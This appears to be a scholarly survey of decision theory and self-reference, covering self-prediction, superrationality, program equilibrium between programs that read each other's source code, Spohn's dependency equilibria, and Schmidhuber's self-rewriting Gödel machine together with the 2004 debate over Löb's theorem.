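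The same squaring makes pressing the Psychopath Button worth −1,000 + 1,100 × 0.95² = −7.25, so Paul refrains, but only just. If his initial credence that he is a psychopath were 4% instead of 5%, pressing would be worth about 14 and he should press. Solomon thinks any sensible theory must recommend pressing at some level of confidence, and he claims only to have narrowed the range.

Risk aversion does not help the man in Damascus choose between symmetric cities, because both carry the same risk. It also does not explain why he should buy Ahmed's coin, which is just as risky as choosing a city. Solomon regards these limits as a virtue, since an explanation that covered every awkward case would be suspect. He also leaves open whether risk aversion is rational. If it isn't, causal theorists can dismiss the preference for the envelope as a familiar mistake.

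### May a deliberating agent predict itself?

In all of these arguments, the agent can have a credence about what it will choose. Levi, Gaifman and, in his early work, Spohn forbid this while the agent is still deliberating.

The ban removes p, so the man's alternation cannot begin. There is a good case for it. A person's credences normally show in the bets they will accept. But if a bookmaker offers the man a bet that pays $10 if he goes to Aleppo, the price he will pay for it reveals little about how likely he thinks he is to go, because he can win by going and the bet gives him a new reason to go. Deliberation also seems not to need probabilities of acts. A mountaineer choosing whether to climb needs to know how likely a storm is and what climbing in one would be like, but not how likely she is to climb. And if the man were certain that he would go to Aleppo, staying would no longer be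 an option and he would have nothing to deliberate about.

This works for the mountaineer, but not when somebody else is predicting the agent. Suppose Death's book is right 90% of the time, whichever city the man chooses, and the man's credence that Death will be in Aleppo is 0.42. By the ordinary rules of probability,

0.42 = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p)

and so p = 0.4. The man has said nothing about his own choice, but his other beliefs commit him to a probability for it. To obey the ban he has to give up one of them. If he gives up his credence about where Death will be, he can't calculate a causal expected utility. If he gives up the 90%, he is exempting himself from a record that he accepts for everyone else.

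He could instead keep the 90% and judge each city only by how likely Death is to be there if he chooses it. That position is consistent, but it is evidential decision theory, which is stable in Gallow's sense and therefore violates the causal Sure Thing Principle. Levi was criticising causal decision theory for requiring agents to predict their own choices. Joyce replied in 2002 by defending such predictions, and Solomon relies on that defence.

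Under the ban, it also matters a great deal when deliberation begins. Levi's restriction covers only present options, so an agent may still predict what it will do later. Spencer uses such a prediction in a sequel to the envelope case. The agent first chooses between a room where she gets $35 and a room where she will face the envelope and the two boxes. If she is a risk-neutral causal theorist, she expects to take a box. If the predictor is right 90% of the time and divides its errors evenly, the box she chooses will contain $7.50 on average, so she takes the $35. She could have had $40 for certain in the other room. Her forecast of her own choice is sound and is the reason she stays out, but if she went in, the ban would require her to stop using it.

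The ban causes no problem if Death guesses at random, because the two conditional probabilities are then equal, p drops out of the equation, and the man can decide without any opinion about what he will do. The more reliable the predictor, the more the man's beliefs about the world depend on what he expects himself to do. Spohn's later theory includes the agent's own decisions in its model of the world.

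## 1983 to 2004: prisoner's dilemmas between procedures that consult each other

Death can fill in his appointment book without knowing what the man expects of him, but in a prisoner's dilemma between two players who reason about each other, each player's prediction depends on the other's. Hofstadter (1983) argued in *Dilemmas for Superrational Thinkers, Leading Up to a Luring Lottery* that such players only need to notice that they reason alike, and don't need to predict each other step by step.

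Hofstadter compares a choice made by pure reasoning to an arithmetic problem. Two schoolchildren who correctly divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, although neither affects the other. If reasoning alone determines the right move in a prisoner's dilemma, all rational players will reach the same answer, so they will all cooperate or all defect. Each does better if all cooperate than if all defect, so a rational player who sees this will cooperate. This holds even if the other players' answers are already in sealed envelopes. A child who corrects 49 to 39 will then expect the other envelopes to contain 39 too, but won't think the correction changed their contents.

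Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, traces Hofstadter's argument to the psychologist Anatol Rapoport in 1966. Hofstadter also tried it out on twenty friends, asking each to choose one move to count against all nineteen others, for money from *Scientific American*. Two cooperators would get $3 each from their game, two defectors would get $1 each, and someone who defected against a cooperator would get $5 and leave the cooperator with nothing. Everyone would have earned $57 if all had cooperated and $19 if all had defected. Fourteen defected and earned $43 each, and the six cooperators earned $15 each. Some of the six had reasons unrelated to Hofstadter's argument. One tossed a coin, and another didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector.

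Hofstadter accepts that it isn't enough for the players to be rational. Each must also rely on the others to be rational, rely on them to rely on everyone else, and so on. He calls reasoners who stand in this relation "superrational". The definition is openly recursive, since superrational thinkers take into account that they belong to a group of superrational thinkers. Hofstadter thinks they can do this in a single step. Once a player sees that the situation is symmetric, only the outcomes in which everyone follows the same rule are left to compare. The rule may involve chance. If two players both cooperate with probability p, each expects to earn

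3p² + 5p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 3p − p²

dollars, which keeps rising until p = 1, so they should cooperate for certain. In another of his puzzles, twenty people may each claim a billion dollars, but nobody gets anything unless exactly one person claims. There the best common rule is to claim with a probability of 1/20, which gives each person a chance of just under 2% of winning.

One of the twenty friends, Scott Buresh, came close to this way of thinking and still defected. He assumed that everybody would think as he had. He had felt like cooperating about a third of the time, so he expected six or seven cooperators, calculated that he would earn about three times as much against them by defecting, and defected. He applied his assumption to people's first inclinations but not to the calculation he did next, which would have led him to predict that everyone would defect. Hofstadter's argument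 therefore requires the players to be alike in whatever finally settles their choice, and to know that they are. Gaifman's doubts about inferring matching choices from mere resemblance also apply here. In *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) say it is controversial, "to say the least", that similar abilities are enough.

Even if players know that they are completely similar, it does not follow that they should cooperate. Two players who both find the dominance argument convincing will both defect, and each can correctly predict that the other will. Hofstadter says that the more convinced a player is of any move, the more certain that player should be that the others will make it. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are then both fixed points. To conclude that they should cooperate, a player has to treat "we all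 cooperate" and "we all defect" as the options. A causal decision theorist will not do this, because a player controls only one of the moves.

### Constrained maximisers

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to justify cooperation without assuming that the players are copies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he made the prisoner's dilemma central to his moral philosophy because, in the cases that interested him, each player gains at least as much from the other's cooperation as they lose by cooperating. With the payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 used earlier, a player always gains 3 from the other's cooperation and loses 1 by cooperating.

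In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier contrasts two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always makes the move with the higher expected utility, and so defects. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people she expects to cooperate and defects against the rest. If people can see each other's dispositions, constrained maximisers can get 3 from one another, while straightforward maximisers get 1 from everybody. Gauthier concludes that it is rational to become a constrained maximiser.

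The definition works well enough when a constrained maximiser meets someone whose behaviour is already settled. But when two constrained maximisers meet, each one's choice depends on what she expects the other to do, and the definition allows both to cooperate or both to defect.

Defining a constrained maximiser as someone who cooperates with other constrained maximisers doesn't avoid this problem, because to check whether anyone fits the definition, she must already know who the constrained maximisers are. People may get past this by trust or habit, but a programmer has to write a test that the machine can carry out.

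The philosopher Peter Danielson ran into this problem when he wrote moral agents as computer programs for *Artificial Morality* (1992). If a conditional cooperator works out its move by running another conditional cooperator, it never gets an answer. One of Danielson's agents avoided this circle by cooperating only with exact copies of itself, which it could identify without running them. He favoured a "reciprocal cooperator", which cooperates only when this is both necessary and sufficient to make the other player cooperate. It defects against an unconditional cooperator, and so gets a payoff of 4 instead of 3. But this definition alone doesn't remove the circle, because when two reciprocal cooperators meet, the result of each one's test depends on the result of the other's.

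### Programs that run each other

The difficulty is easiest to see in a program. Call it N, and let it receive the opponent's program as input. N runs the opponent's program, giving it N as its own input. If the result is "cooperate", N cooperates, and if the result is "defect", N defects. Against a program that always makes the same move, N needs one run and then matches that move. Now let two copies, N₁ and N₂, play each other:

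1. N₁ needs N₂'s move, so it runs N₂ with N₁ as input.
2. This run of N₂ needs N₁'s move, so it runs N₁ with N₂ as input.
3. This run of N₁ needs N₂'s move, so it runs N₂ with N₁ as input, exactly as in step 1.

Each run waits for the one it has started, and because the chain never ends, no run returns an answer. Martin Gardner, another of Hofstadter's friends, complained of the same "endless regresses" and then defected. Decades later, researchers ended the regress by having each program sometimes cooperate at random without running the other.

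Howard considers a time limit instead. A program could simulate its opponent for a fixed number of steps, defect if the opponent hasn't finished by then, and otherwise copy the move the opponent is about to make. An opponent that finishes in time effectively faces Newcomb's problem. The simulator will match its move, so the opponent should cooperate despite the dominance argument.

But two copies of the simulator will defect against each other. To finish within the limit, a copy would have to simulate the other to the end, which takes at least as many steps as the other needs, and then take a few more steps to make its move. Since the copies are identical, each would need more steps than the other, which is impossible, so both run out of time. A program with a higher limit could predict them, but a program with a still higher limit could predict that one, and Howard notes that no program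 has the highest limit.

With some pairs of programs, no amount of time would help. Let a copier make the same move as its opponent, and let a contrarian make the opposite move to its opponent's. There are only four possible outcomes:

| Copier | Contrarian | Instruction broken |
|---|---|---|
| cooperates | cooperates | contrarian's |
| defects | defects | contrarian's |
| cooperates | defects | copier's |
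| defects | cooperates | copier's |

In 2011 Wiebe van der Hoek, Cees Witteveen and Michael Wooldridge proposed that programs with conditions on each other's moves should play a fixed point, meaning a pair of moves that satisfies all the conditions. LaVictoire and colleagues object that in many interesting cases there are several fixed points or none, so the proposal doesn't determine what a program should do. For example, N and its copy have two fixed points, while the copier and the contrarian have none.

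A contrarian also rules out a perfect predictor. Suppose a program always halts and correctly predicts every other program that halts. A contrarian can run this predictor on the contrarian's own source code and do the opposite of what it predicts. The contrarian halts because the predictor does, and the prediction is wrong.

Canning (1992), in *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium*, responds by restricting both the games and the opponents. Two algorithms with access to each other can play rationally if the game belongs to a natural class of solvable games and the opponent's algorithm is also rational. The outcome is then a Nash equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection, so these restrictions make the computation possible but don't bring about cooperation.

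### Comparing texts

In an unpublished 1984 paper, the economist Preston McAfee described a way for programs to cooperate without predicting anything. Howard found it independently in 1988. Their program compares the opponent's text with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and defects otherwise. Howard called this strategy MIRROR, and LaVictoire and colleagues call it CliqueBot. It always halts, because both texts are finite and it doesn't run either of them.

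In Howard's version of the game, mutual cooperation is worth 2, mutual defection 1, and defecting against a cooperator 3. He imagines a tournament where five copies of MIRROR and five programs that always defect all play each other once. Each defector gets 1 from each of its nine games, for a total of 9. Each copy of MIRROR gets 2 from each of the four other copies and 1 from each of the five defectors, for a total of 13.

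Such a program cannot store its whole text for comparison, because the stored text would have to include a copy of itself, and so on. Howard solves this with a set of instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. The program checks that the first part of the opponent's text matches the quoted passage, and that the rest is that passage in quotation marks. He also gives a working program in BASIC, with eighteen lines of instructions, eighteen lines of data that repeat them, and an END. It reads through its data twice, checking first that those lines appear in the opponent as instructions, and then that they appear as data.

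McAfee used the language of recursion theory, the mathematical study of what programs can compute. The general result behind the trick is Stephen Kleene's 1938 recursion theorem. The theorem is that if all possible programs are numbered and f(e, x) is any computable function of two numbers, then some program e returns f(e, x) for every input x. In effect, a programmer can always write a program that refers to its own number. MIRROR is such a program, with f(e, x) defined as "cooperate" if x = e and "defect" otherwise.

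The proof is short:

1. For any program n that takes two inputs, let s(n) be the number of the program that results from fixing its first input at n. So program s(n), given x, returns what program n returns given n and x.
2. The function f(s(n), x) is computable, so some program k computes it from n and x.
3. Let e = s(k). Given x, program e returns what program k returns given k and x, which is f(s(k), x). Since s(k) = e, this is f(e, x).

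Giving k its own number as input serves the same purpose as Howard's quotation marks. The program contains a description of one part of itself, from which it can reconstruct the whole.

### Program equilibrium

Twenty years after McAfee, Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) put the same program into a general theory. Tennenholtz starts from John von Neumann's idea that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. In his game, the players choose programs instead of moves, and a computer runs the programs, each of which can read all the others. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game, meaning a set of programs, one per player, such that no player can do better by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs. Tennenholtz allows only programs without loops, so that every program halts.

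Two copies of the text-comparing program form such an equilibrium. With the payoffs used earlier, each player gets 3. If one player submits a different program, even one that differs by a single character, the other program defects, and the deviating player gets at most 1. Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium, because neither player can get more than 1 against a program that always defects.

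Tennenholtz then proves that a combination of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium exactly when it meets two conditions. The players must be able to produce it by each choosing a move, or a lottery over moves, and every player must get at least the best payoff they can secure when all the others play to hold it down. In the prisoner's dilemma this minimum is 1, because a player facing a defector can do no better than defect. Economists call such results "folk theorems". The older ones concern repeated games, in which players can punish a defection in later rounds. Here a single round is enough, because the programs can detect a deviation before anybody moves.

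In the proof, all the players submit the same program, which lists each player's part and the punishment for each player who might deviate. Each copy compares every other player's program text with its own. If a player's text differs, the copy carries out the punishment for that player, and otherwise it plays its own part. The parts can differ even though the text is the same, because each copy can look up which player it is acting for.

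This result does not single out cooperation. Suppose the agreed program makes the first player always cooperate, while the second cooperates with a probability of 0.4. The first player expects 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, and the second expects 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.6. This is also a program equilibrium, since the first player would get at most 1 by submitting something else. The theorem doesn't explain how the players would agree on one of the many possible programs, and if they fail to agree, they punish each other.

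### A renamed variable

Suppose two programmers both decide to submit MIRROR, but one calls a variable "line" and the other calls it "row". The programs follow the same rule, but their texts differ, so both defect and get 1 each instead of 3. Howard saw that a few extra spaces would have the same effect. A population could split into many types with only minute differences, each cooperating with its own type and defecting against all the others. He remarks that this also happens in the real world.

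The programmers could include a list of acceptable opponents, but then each must foresee what the other will write. Howard suggests comparing only the part of the program that handles the prisoner's dilemma, as though it were a gene for playing that game. This also answers the objection that two identical programs are one player and so are not in a dilemma, because the programs could differ in every other respect and would still have separate payoffs. However, the comparison requires a program to identify which part of its opponent will determine the move, and there is no general method for that.

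The obstacle is Rice's theorem, a result in recursion theory. It implies that no program can always determine from another program's text whether that program computes a function with a given property, unless all computable functions have the property or none do. In particular, no program can recognise exactly the programs that behave as it does.

In *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma* (2000), Nakayama looked for a relation between programs that is looser than identical text but stricter than identical behaviour. Adding instructions that don't affect what a program does produces its "descendants", and Nakayama calls two programs kin if they have a common ancestor. He assumes that, in the numbering of programs, an ancestor's number is never higher than a descendant's, so a program can test for kinship by checking a finite list of possible ancestors. The recursion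 theorem then guarantees a program that cooperates with its kin and defects against all others. All its kin follow the same rule, and there can be infinitely many of them. A later paper, *Mutual Cooperation and Unilateral Altruism in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives a fuller account.

His method works for any relation between programs that a computer can always check, such as being identical except for variable names. But two programs with different tests for kinship may still defect against each other. Nakayama shows that a program cannot extend its cooperation to every kin-recogniser of every family because, by Rice's theorem, it cannot identify them all.

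By Rice's theorem, a computer cannot decide which programs behave exactly like a kin-recognising program x. It can decide which programs are kin to x, so the two sets must differ. Since all of x's kin behave like x, there must be some other program z that behaves like x without being kin to it. Like x, z cooperates with all of x's kin, but they defect against z because it is not kin, so they get 4 and z gets 0. Two copies of z also defect against each other, because z is not kin to x.

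Nakayama calls z altruistic and attributes its altruism to the limits of computation. He also shows that such programs would die out under natural selection, while kin-recognisers would survive. But z's behaviour is better described as a failure of recognition than as altruism. Howard's BASIC program shows how easily this can happen. If someone adds a space to one of its instructions without making the same change in the data, the altered program will still recognise the original and cooperate with it, but the original will not recognise the altered program and will defect.

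Other researchers gave up on comparing programs' source code. *Loebian cooperation, version 2*, a LessWrong post, uses a proof checker to try to make programs cooperate regardless of their coding style or comments.

### Is it rational to cooperate with a copy?

The idea of players who can read each other's programs owes much to the economist Ken Binmore. Howard credits him with suggesting that game theorists study players with their Gödel numbers, numerical codes for their programs, written on their foreheads. Yet LaVictoire and colleagues note that Binmore rejected cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma as irrational.

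They quote a passage from 1987 in which Binmore argues that a player must be able to cope with opponents who reason differently, and to exploit them if they play badly. He compares a theory that only works when everybody follows it to a bridge expert who usually loses and explains that he would have won if his opponents had played correctly. The comparison fits superrationality well, because Hofstadter's argument is about how to play against others who accept it, and fourteen of his twenty friends did not.

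Text comparison is less vulnerable to this criticism. MIRROR cannot lose to an opponent that reasons differently, because it defects against everything except its own copies. It scores 4 against a program that always cooperates. But it misses opportunities. For example, it scores only 1 against a program that would have cooperated if MIRROR had.

Whether cooperation between copies is rational depends on what the players are choosing. If they choose moves, and neither move affects the other, defecting is worth 1 more whatever the opponent does, so Binmore is right. Tennenholtz's players choose programs. A programmer who changes "cooperate" to "defect" also changes the text that the other program reads, which causes it to defect. So even a causal decision theorist should submit the text-comparing program if the opponent will too. But neither copy computes what would happen if it defected, because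 the programmer has done all the reasoning in advance. The dominance argument would apply again to a program that had to work out its own move when it ran.

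## From 1999: models that contain the agent's own decisions

Tennenholtz's programmers have a reason to submit a cooperative program because the other program can read it. Wolfgang Spohn looked for a similar reason in human decisions. People often make a decision well before they act on it, and the decision can have effects of its own. It may show in a person's face, for example, or help somebody else predict the act.

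Spohn took a first step in *Strategic Rationality* (1999), where he argued that a plan should make later acts depend on what the agent will then believe and want, as well as on external events. Ulysses, for example, had his sailors tie him to the mast because he expected the Sirens to change what he wanted. Spohn still accepted defection in a single prisoner's dilemma and taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but repeated play troubled him. If two players know that they will play exactly 100 rounds, they should defect in the last one, so they have no reason to cooperate in the one before, and so on back to the first. An agent who reasons similarly when facing Newcomb's problem on 100 days earns $100,000 instead of $100 million. Spohn tried to block the argument for repeated games while keeping his advice for a single round, then withdrew the attempt and concluded that the single-round advice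 was wrong.

### The toxin puzzle

Spohn (2003), in *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations*, tests his new theory on a puzzle that Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A rich scientist shows you a glass of toxin that would make you feel very sick for three hours but do no lasting harm. She will pay you $10,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it at noon tomorrow. She will check your intention with a reliable brain scan, and the payment doesn't depend on whether you actually drink the toxin. By noon the payment will be settled, so you will have no reason to drink. You know this in advance, so it seems you can't form the intention.

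An ordinary decision model has nodes for acts and nodes for events outside the agent's direct control, with arrows from causes to effects. In such a model, drinking causes only the sickness, so abstaining is better whatever the scan showed. Spohn's "reflexive" model adds a node for the agent's decision situation, meaning the beliefs and desires that lead to the act. For Spohn, to intend to drink is to be in a situation where drinking is the best option. This situation has two effects:

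scan result ← decision → act

If you would pay $1,000 to avoid the sickness, deciding to drink is worth $9,000 and deciding to abstain is worth nothing, so you should decide to drink and then drink.

This works only if you decide before midnight. If you wait until noon, the scan will happen before you decide, and you will abstain and earn nothing. Spohn thinks a real decision includes the intention not to reopen the question, so if you expect to decide again at noon, you haven't decided yet. Each act in his models therefore has exactly one decision node. He accepts that people change their minds, but his models represent how the agent sees the situation, which may differ from what happens.

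### From decisions back to acts

Spohn still regards himself as a causal decision theorist, so he needs to turn the reflexive model back into an ordinary one that ranks acts. He first deletes the decision node. The scan result and the act remain correlated because they had a common cause, so an arrow has to join them. Normally it would run from the earlier event, the scan, to the later one, the act. But he then deletes every arrow into the act, since a deliberating agent treats the act as up to her. That would remove the new arrow, and abstaining would be best again.

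To prevent this, Spohn draws the arrow from the act to the scan, although the scan comes first. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) explains that the arrow reflects a common cause that the smaller model leaves out, not backward causation. With this arrow, drinking has the higher expected utility.

Spohn's conclusion depends on the direction of this arrow. He points out that if the decision had a side effect after the act, the arrow would run forwards and remain, and he argues that the timing of a side effect shouldn't matter. But a causal theorist could treat both cases alike by dropping both arrows, because the act causes neither side effect. The underlying disagreement is over whether an agent should evaluate the act or the decision that produces it. Spohn holds that when the two evaluations differ, only the evaluation of the decision is rational.

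The smaller model also solves a problem of self-reference. The decision node must contain the agent's present view of her situation, but the reflexive model also represents that view, and a model can't contain itself. Spohn therefore puts only the smaller model inside the node. It includes everything the agent needs to choose an act, but leaves out her certainty that she is in this situation and anything that follows from that certainty, such as how likely she is to choose each act. His earlier ban on self-prediction still applies in the smaller model, while the reflexive model may contain predictions of any act.

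### Deciding about the boxes early

The philosopher Ellery Eells had already given a reflexive analysis of Newcomb's problem in 1982. He supposed that some unknown earlier factor causes both the decision and the prediction. Once the agent takes into account what she knows about her decision situation, her act gives her no further evidence about the factor or the prediction, so she should take both boxes. Spohn suggests instead that the decision itself causes the prediction. Deciding on one box then has the higher expected utility, just as taking one box does in evidential decision theory.

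A medical example shows why Spohn thinks this differs from evidential decision theory. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both lung cancer and the desire to smoke. Spohn agrees with other causal theorists that someone with the desire may as well smoke. He would advise against it only if the desire itself caused cancer by some route other than smoking.

In Newcomb's problem, however, the predictor fills the boxes before the agent starts to deliberate, so her decision must predate even her deliberation. Spohn replies that people can be committed to things they have never considered, just as they can believe that there are no polar bears in Africa before anybody asks. On his view, a rational agent discovers while deliberating that she was committed to taking one box all along. The predictor knew this because it had seen how rationally she behaved on other occasions. Spohn admits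 that this may be the weak part of his account.

Spohn also says that it is rational to place the decision early because this has a higher expected utility. But an agent in front of the boxes can only choose which model to believe, not when she became committed, and believing a model because she would get more money if it were true is wishful thinking. Spohn's models don't represent the choice of when to decide, and he says that nobody knows the right general rule for agents with several decisions to make. He grants that the advice depends on how the predictor works, and claims only that one-boxing is rational for an agent who is confident enough that her decision influenced the prediction.

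The same approach would give the man in Damascus a stable answer. If his decision causes the entry in Death's book, he should stay, as an evidential decision theorist would. But Death filled in the book weeks ago, so this works only if the man was already committed then.

### Dependency equilibrium

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player is both an agent and the other's predictor. Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*, gives a short account of a solution that he had thought of in 1982 and dismissed as nonsense. A Nash equilibrium treats the players' acts as independent, but Spohn allows any joint distribution p, which assigns a probability to each combination of acts. It is a dependency equilibrium if, for each player, every act a with positive probability satisfies

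Σ p(b | a) × u(a, b) ≥ Σ p(b | a′) × u(a′, b)

for every alternative a′. The sums run over the other player's acts b, and u is the player's utility. Each player thus does only what has the highest expected utility given that they do it.

If a′ has probability zero, as defection does when both players are certain to cooperate, p(b | a′) is undefined. Spohn therefore uses a sequence of distributions that approach p and give every combination of actions a positive probability. If the inequality holds in the limit for some such sequence, p is a dependency equilibrium.

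For mutual cooperation, we can use the following distribution, where ε is a small positive number:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 1 − ε − 2ε² | ε² |
| **Player defects** | ε² | ε |

Given that one player defects, the other defects with probability ε/(ε + ε²), or 1/(1 + ε), which approaches 1 as ε shrinks. The probability that the other player cooperates, given that the first does, also approaches 1. With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating is therefore worth 3 in the limit and defecting is worth 1, so mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium.

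A sequence in which each player defects independently with probability ε would give a different answer, because a defector would almost always meet a cooperator and defecting would be worth nearly 4. Spohn's definition requires only that some suitable sequence exists. Once both players are certain to cooperate, their behaviour doesn't show which sequence is appropriate, so the equilibrium depends on what they believe would happen if they defected.

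The economist Robert Aumann had introduced a better-known solution for dependent choices, correlated equilibrium, in 1974. A mediator draws a combination of acts from an agreed distribution and tells each player only their own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player told to cooperate gains 1 by defecting, so only mutual defection qualifies. Aumann's players consider breaking the correlation, whereas Spohn's assume it holds when they compare their acts.

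### Entangled players

Dependency equilibrium seems to require Ann's and Bob's acts to influence each other. Spohn replies that correlated events may instead have a common cause. The players' acts don't influence each other, but their decisions take time to form and may interact during that time. *Dependency Equilibria*, a later manuscript by Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus, gives the example of two criminals whose beliefs have become entangled over a long career together, and who needn't give up these beliefs when the police separate them.

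But a shared past is not enough to give Ann a reason to cooperate, just as Eells's earlier factor gave an agent who knew her own decision no reason to take one box. Ann's decision has to influence Bob's. Spohn accepts that both prisoners should defect if their decisions don't interact, but he thinks they may see their decisions as entangled, even without communicating, because full rationality requires it.

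In a dialogue in the 2003 paper, an opponent complains that such players seem to choose their beliefs for the sake of the payoff. Spohn says he still feels the opponent's doubts strongly, but he answers that the players believe in their common rationality and that this belief has consequences. However, mutual defection is also a dependency equilibrium, so common rationality leads to cooperation only if the players already expect each other to pick the best equilibrium. Spohn criticises a principle close to Hofstadter's superrationality, that rational agents in the same situation act alike, for allowing mutual defection, which his own definition also allows.

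The opponent also asks why an agent shouldn't reconsider at the last moment. When the toxin drinker raises the glass, the money is already in her account and she would be better off putting the glass down. Spohn replies that she can reconsider but shouldn't, since a decision that left this open would not have been genuine and would not have earned the money. He thinks she needs only enough strength of will to overcome her disgust, not an external penalty, to keep to her decision.

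This reply is less convincing in the prisoner's dilemma, where a player who breaks the commitment gains by it and harms only the other player. Spohn calls this the hardest question. He suggests that people who can commit themselves individually can also commit themselves jointly, in a way that makes it irrational for either to break the commitment. He doesn't explain what would make it irrational, and claims only that the players *may* regard themselves as entangled. He thinks this is enough for repeated games, because the argument that starts from the last round works only if defection is the only rational choice in that round.

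### Choosing among the equilibria

The prisoner's dilemma has infinitely many dependency equilibria, which Spohn divides into two families. His payoffs differ slightly from those used here, but the pattern is the same. In one family, each player cooperates with the same probability x, from 0 to 1, and has an expected payoff of 1 + 2x. When x is 1/2, there is a 1/3 chance that both cooperate, a 1/3 chance that both defect, and a 1/3 chance that they make different moves. Cooperating and defecting then each have an expected payoff of 2. In the other family, the players' expected payoffs add up to 4 but can be as unequal as 3 and 1. No equilibrium gives either player more than mutual cooperation does, so mutual cooperation is the natural one to pick.

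Other games have no such obvious choice. Suppose Ann and Bob want to go to a concert together, but Ann prefers Bach and Bob prefers Stravinsky. Each gets 2 if they meet at their own favourite, 1 if they meet at the other concert and 0 if they don't meet. Meeting at either concert is a dependency equilibrium, and neither is better for both of them. In another equilibrium they never meet, because they both go to their own favourite with a probability of two thirds and otherwise both go to the other's favourite. Neither has a reason to prefer one concert, because each expects to miss the other whichever they choose. Spohn replies that ordinary game theory also has to select among equilibria, and that theories of bargaining should help in both cases.

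But the selection problem is usually much larger for dependency equilibria. Portakal and Sturmfels, in *Geometry of Dependency Equilibria* (2022), study the set of these equilibria with algebraic geometry. When every act has a positive probability, all of a player's acts must have the same conditional expected utility. Clearing the fractions gives polynomial equations, whose solutions form the "Spohn variety". A typical game's Nash equilibria are isolated points. With two players who have two acts each, the polynomial equations remove two of the three dimensions of the space of joint distributions, which leaves a curve. With three acts each, they remove four of eight dimensions, which leaves four. *The GameTheory package for Macaulay2* (2025) presents software that computes the equations for a given game.

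Mutual cooperation is at the edge of the space of distributions. Defection has probability zero there, so the definition needs a limit. Another paper called *Dependency equilibria* (2024) proposes two alternative definitions for such cases. *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) keeps Spohn's limit and notes that a stricter definition would exclude some Nash equilibria.

To find a process that could lead players to one equilibrium, Spohn and colleagues adapt Skyrms's account of deliberation to players with entangled beliefs. They propose two kinds of dynamics that may lead to a dependency equilibrium if they converge at all. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) examines smaller sets of equilibria, using a graph to specify which players' acts may depend on each other. These sets range from the Nash equilibria, when the graph has no links, to the dependency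 equilibria, when it has every possible link. A two-player game such as the prisoner's dilemma has only one possible link, so the method gives no intermediate set for it.

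## From 2003: expected utility for agents that rewrite themselves

Spohn's agents represent their own decisions but never replace the procedure that produces them. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program, the Gödel machine, that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that approves rewrites, once it has proved that the rewrite would raise its expected utility.

Schmidhuber explains the design in detail in a later paper, also called *Gödel Machines*. The initial software has two parts. One part interacts with the environment, using any ordinary learning method, and needn't be very good. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial software, the rewards, the rules of probability and whatever the designers know about the environment. The software can contain a description of itself for the same reason that Howard's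 BASIC program could contain its own text.

The usual measure of utility is the total reward the machine can expect during the rest of its life:

u(s, Env) = E[ Σ r(τ) | s, Env ]

Here s is the machine's internal state, Env is the state of the environment, r(τ) is the reward at time τ, and the sum runs from the present to the end of the machine's expected life. Time spent on proofs reduces expected utility, because the machine could have used that time to earn rewards.

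A rewrite happens as follows:

1. The proof searcher writes a candidate program, which may overwrite any of the machine's software.
2. It tries to prove a "target theorem", which states that running the candidate at a certain time t₁ has a higher utility than continuing the search.
3. If it finds a proof before t₁, it waits until t₁ and then hands control to the candidate.

The theorem has to concern a moment slightly in the future because checking the proof takes time.

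A candidate passes only if running it is better than continuing the search, which covers every better rewrite that the machine might find later. Schmidhuber therefore argues that the method does not greedily accept the first improvement it finds. He calls an accepted rewrite globally optimal, though only relative to the machine's resources and its initial way of searching. A mediocre rewrite can pass if a better one would take a century to find.

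The argument also assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning that they don't lead to a contradiction. But the axioms need to be sound, meaning that everything they prove is true. A consistent theory can prove false statements, and a false target theorem could lead the machine to make a harmful rewrite.

Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove, and that in some environments it will never prove a target theorem. He expects other cases to be easy. For example, doubling the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher should be worth the short time the change takes, and the machine can prove this without calculating either utility exactly.

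### The exchange of October 2004

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), doubted that the machine could approve a new proof verifier. He discussed this in October 2004 on SL4 and AGI, two mailing lists about advanced artificial intelligence. He worried that the machine would have to prove "if the new verifier accepts P, then P" (quoted in Yudkowsky, 2004, *A difficulty with AI reflectivity*). If the new verifier accepts the same proofs as the old one, this amounts to □P → P, and by Löb's theorem the machine can prove that only when it can already prove P.

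Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, replied that the machine only needs to prove that whenever the new verifier accepts P, either P is true or the old verifier would have accepted it. Wei Dai thought Yudkowsky had misunderstood the purpose of a new prover, which is to prove the same theorems faster. The machine therefore only has to prove that both provers reach exactly the same theorems. Neither condition requires the machine to show that its theorems are true, so Löb's theorem doesn't rule either out.

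Yudkowsky's answer was that a faster equivalent is not always an improvement. He imagined a machine whose initial program keeps pressing a button that gives it the equivalent of an electric shock. Doubling the program's speed would make the shocks twice as frequent. To show that a speedup is good, the machine must assume that the program it is speeding up works. Likewise, Schmidhuber's faster proof searcher is an improvement only if the rewrites it finds are improvements. To prove that they are, the machine would have to show that any target theorem it proves is true, which is □P → P again.

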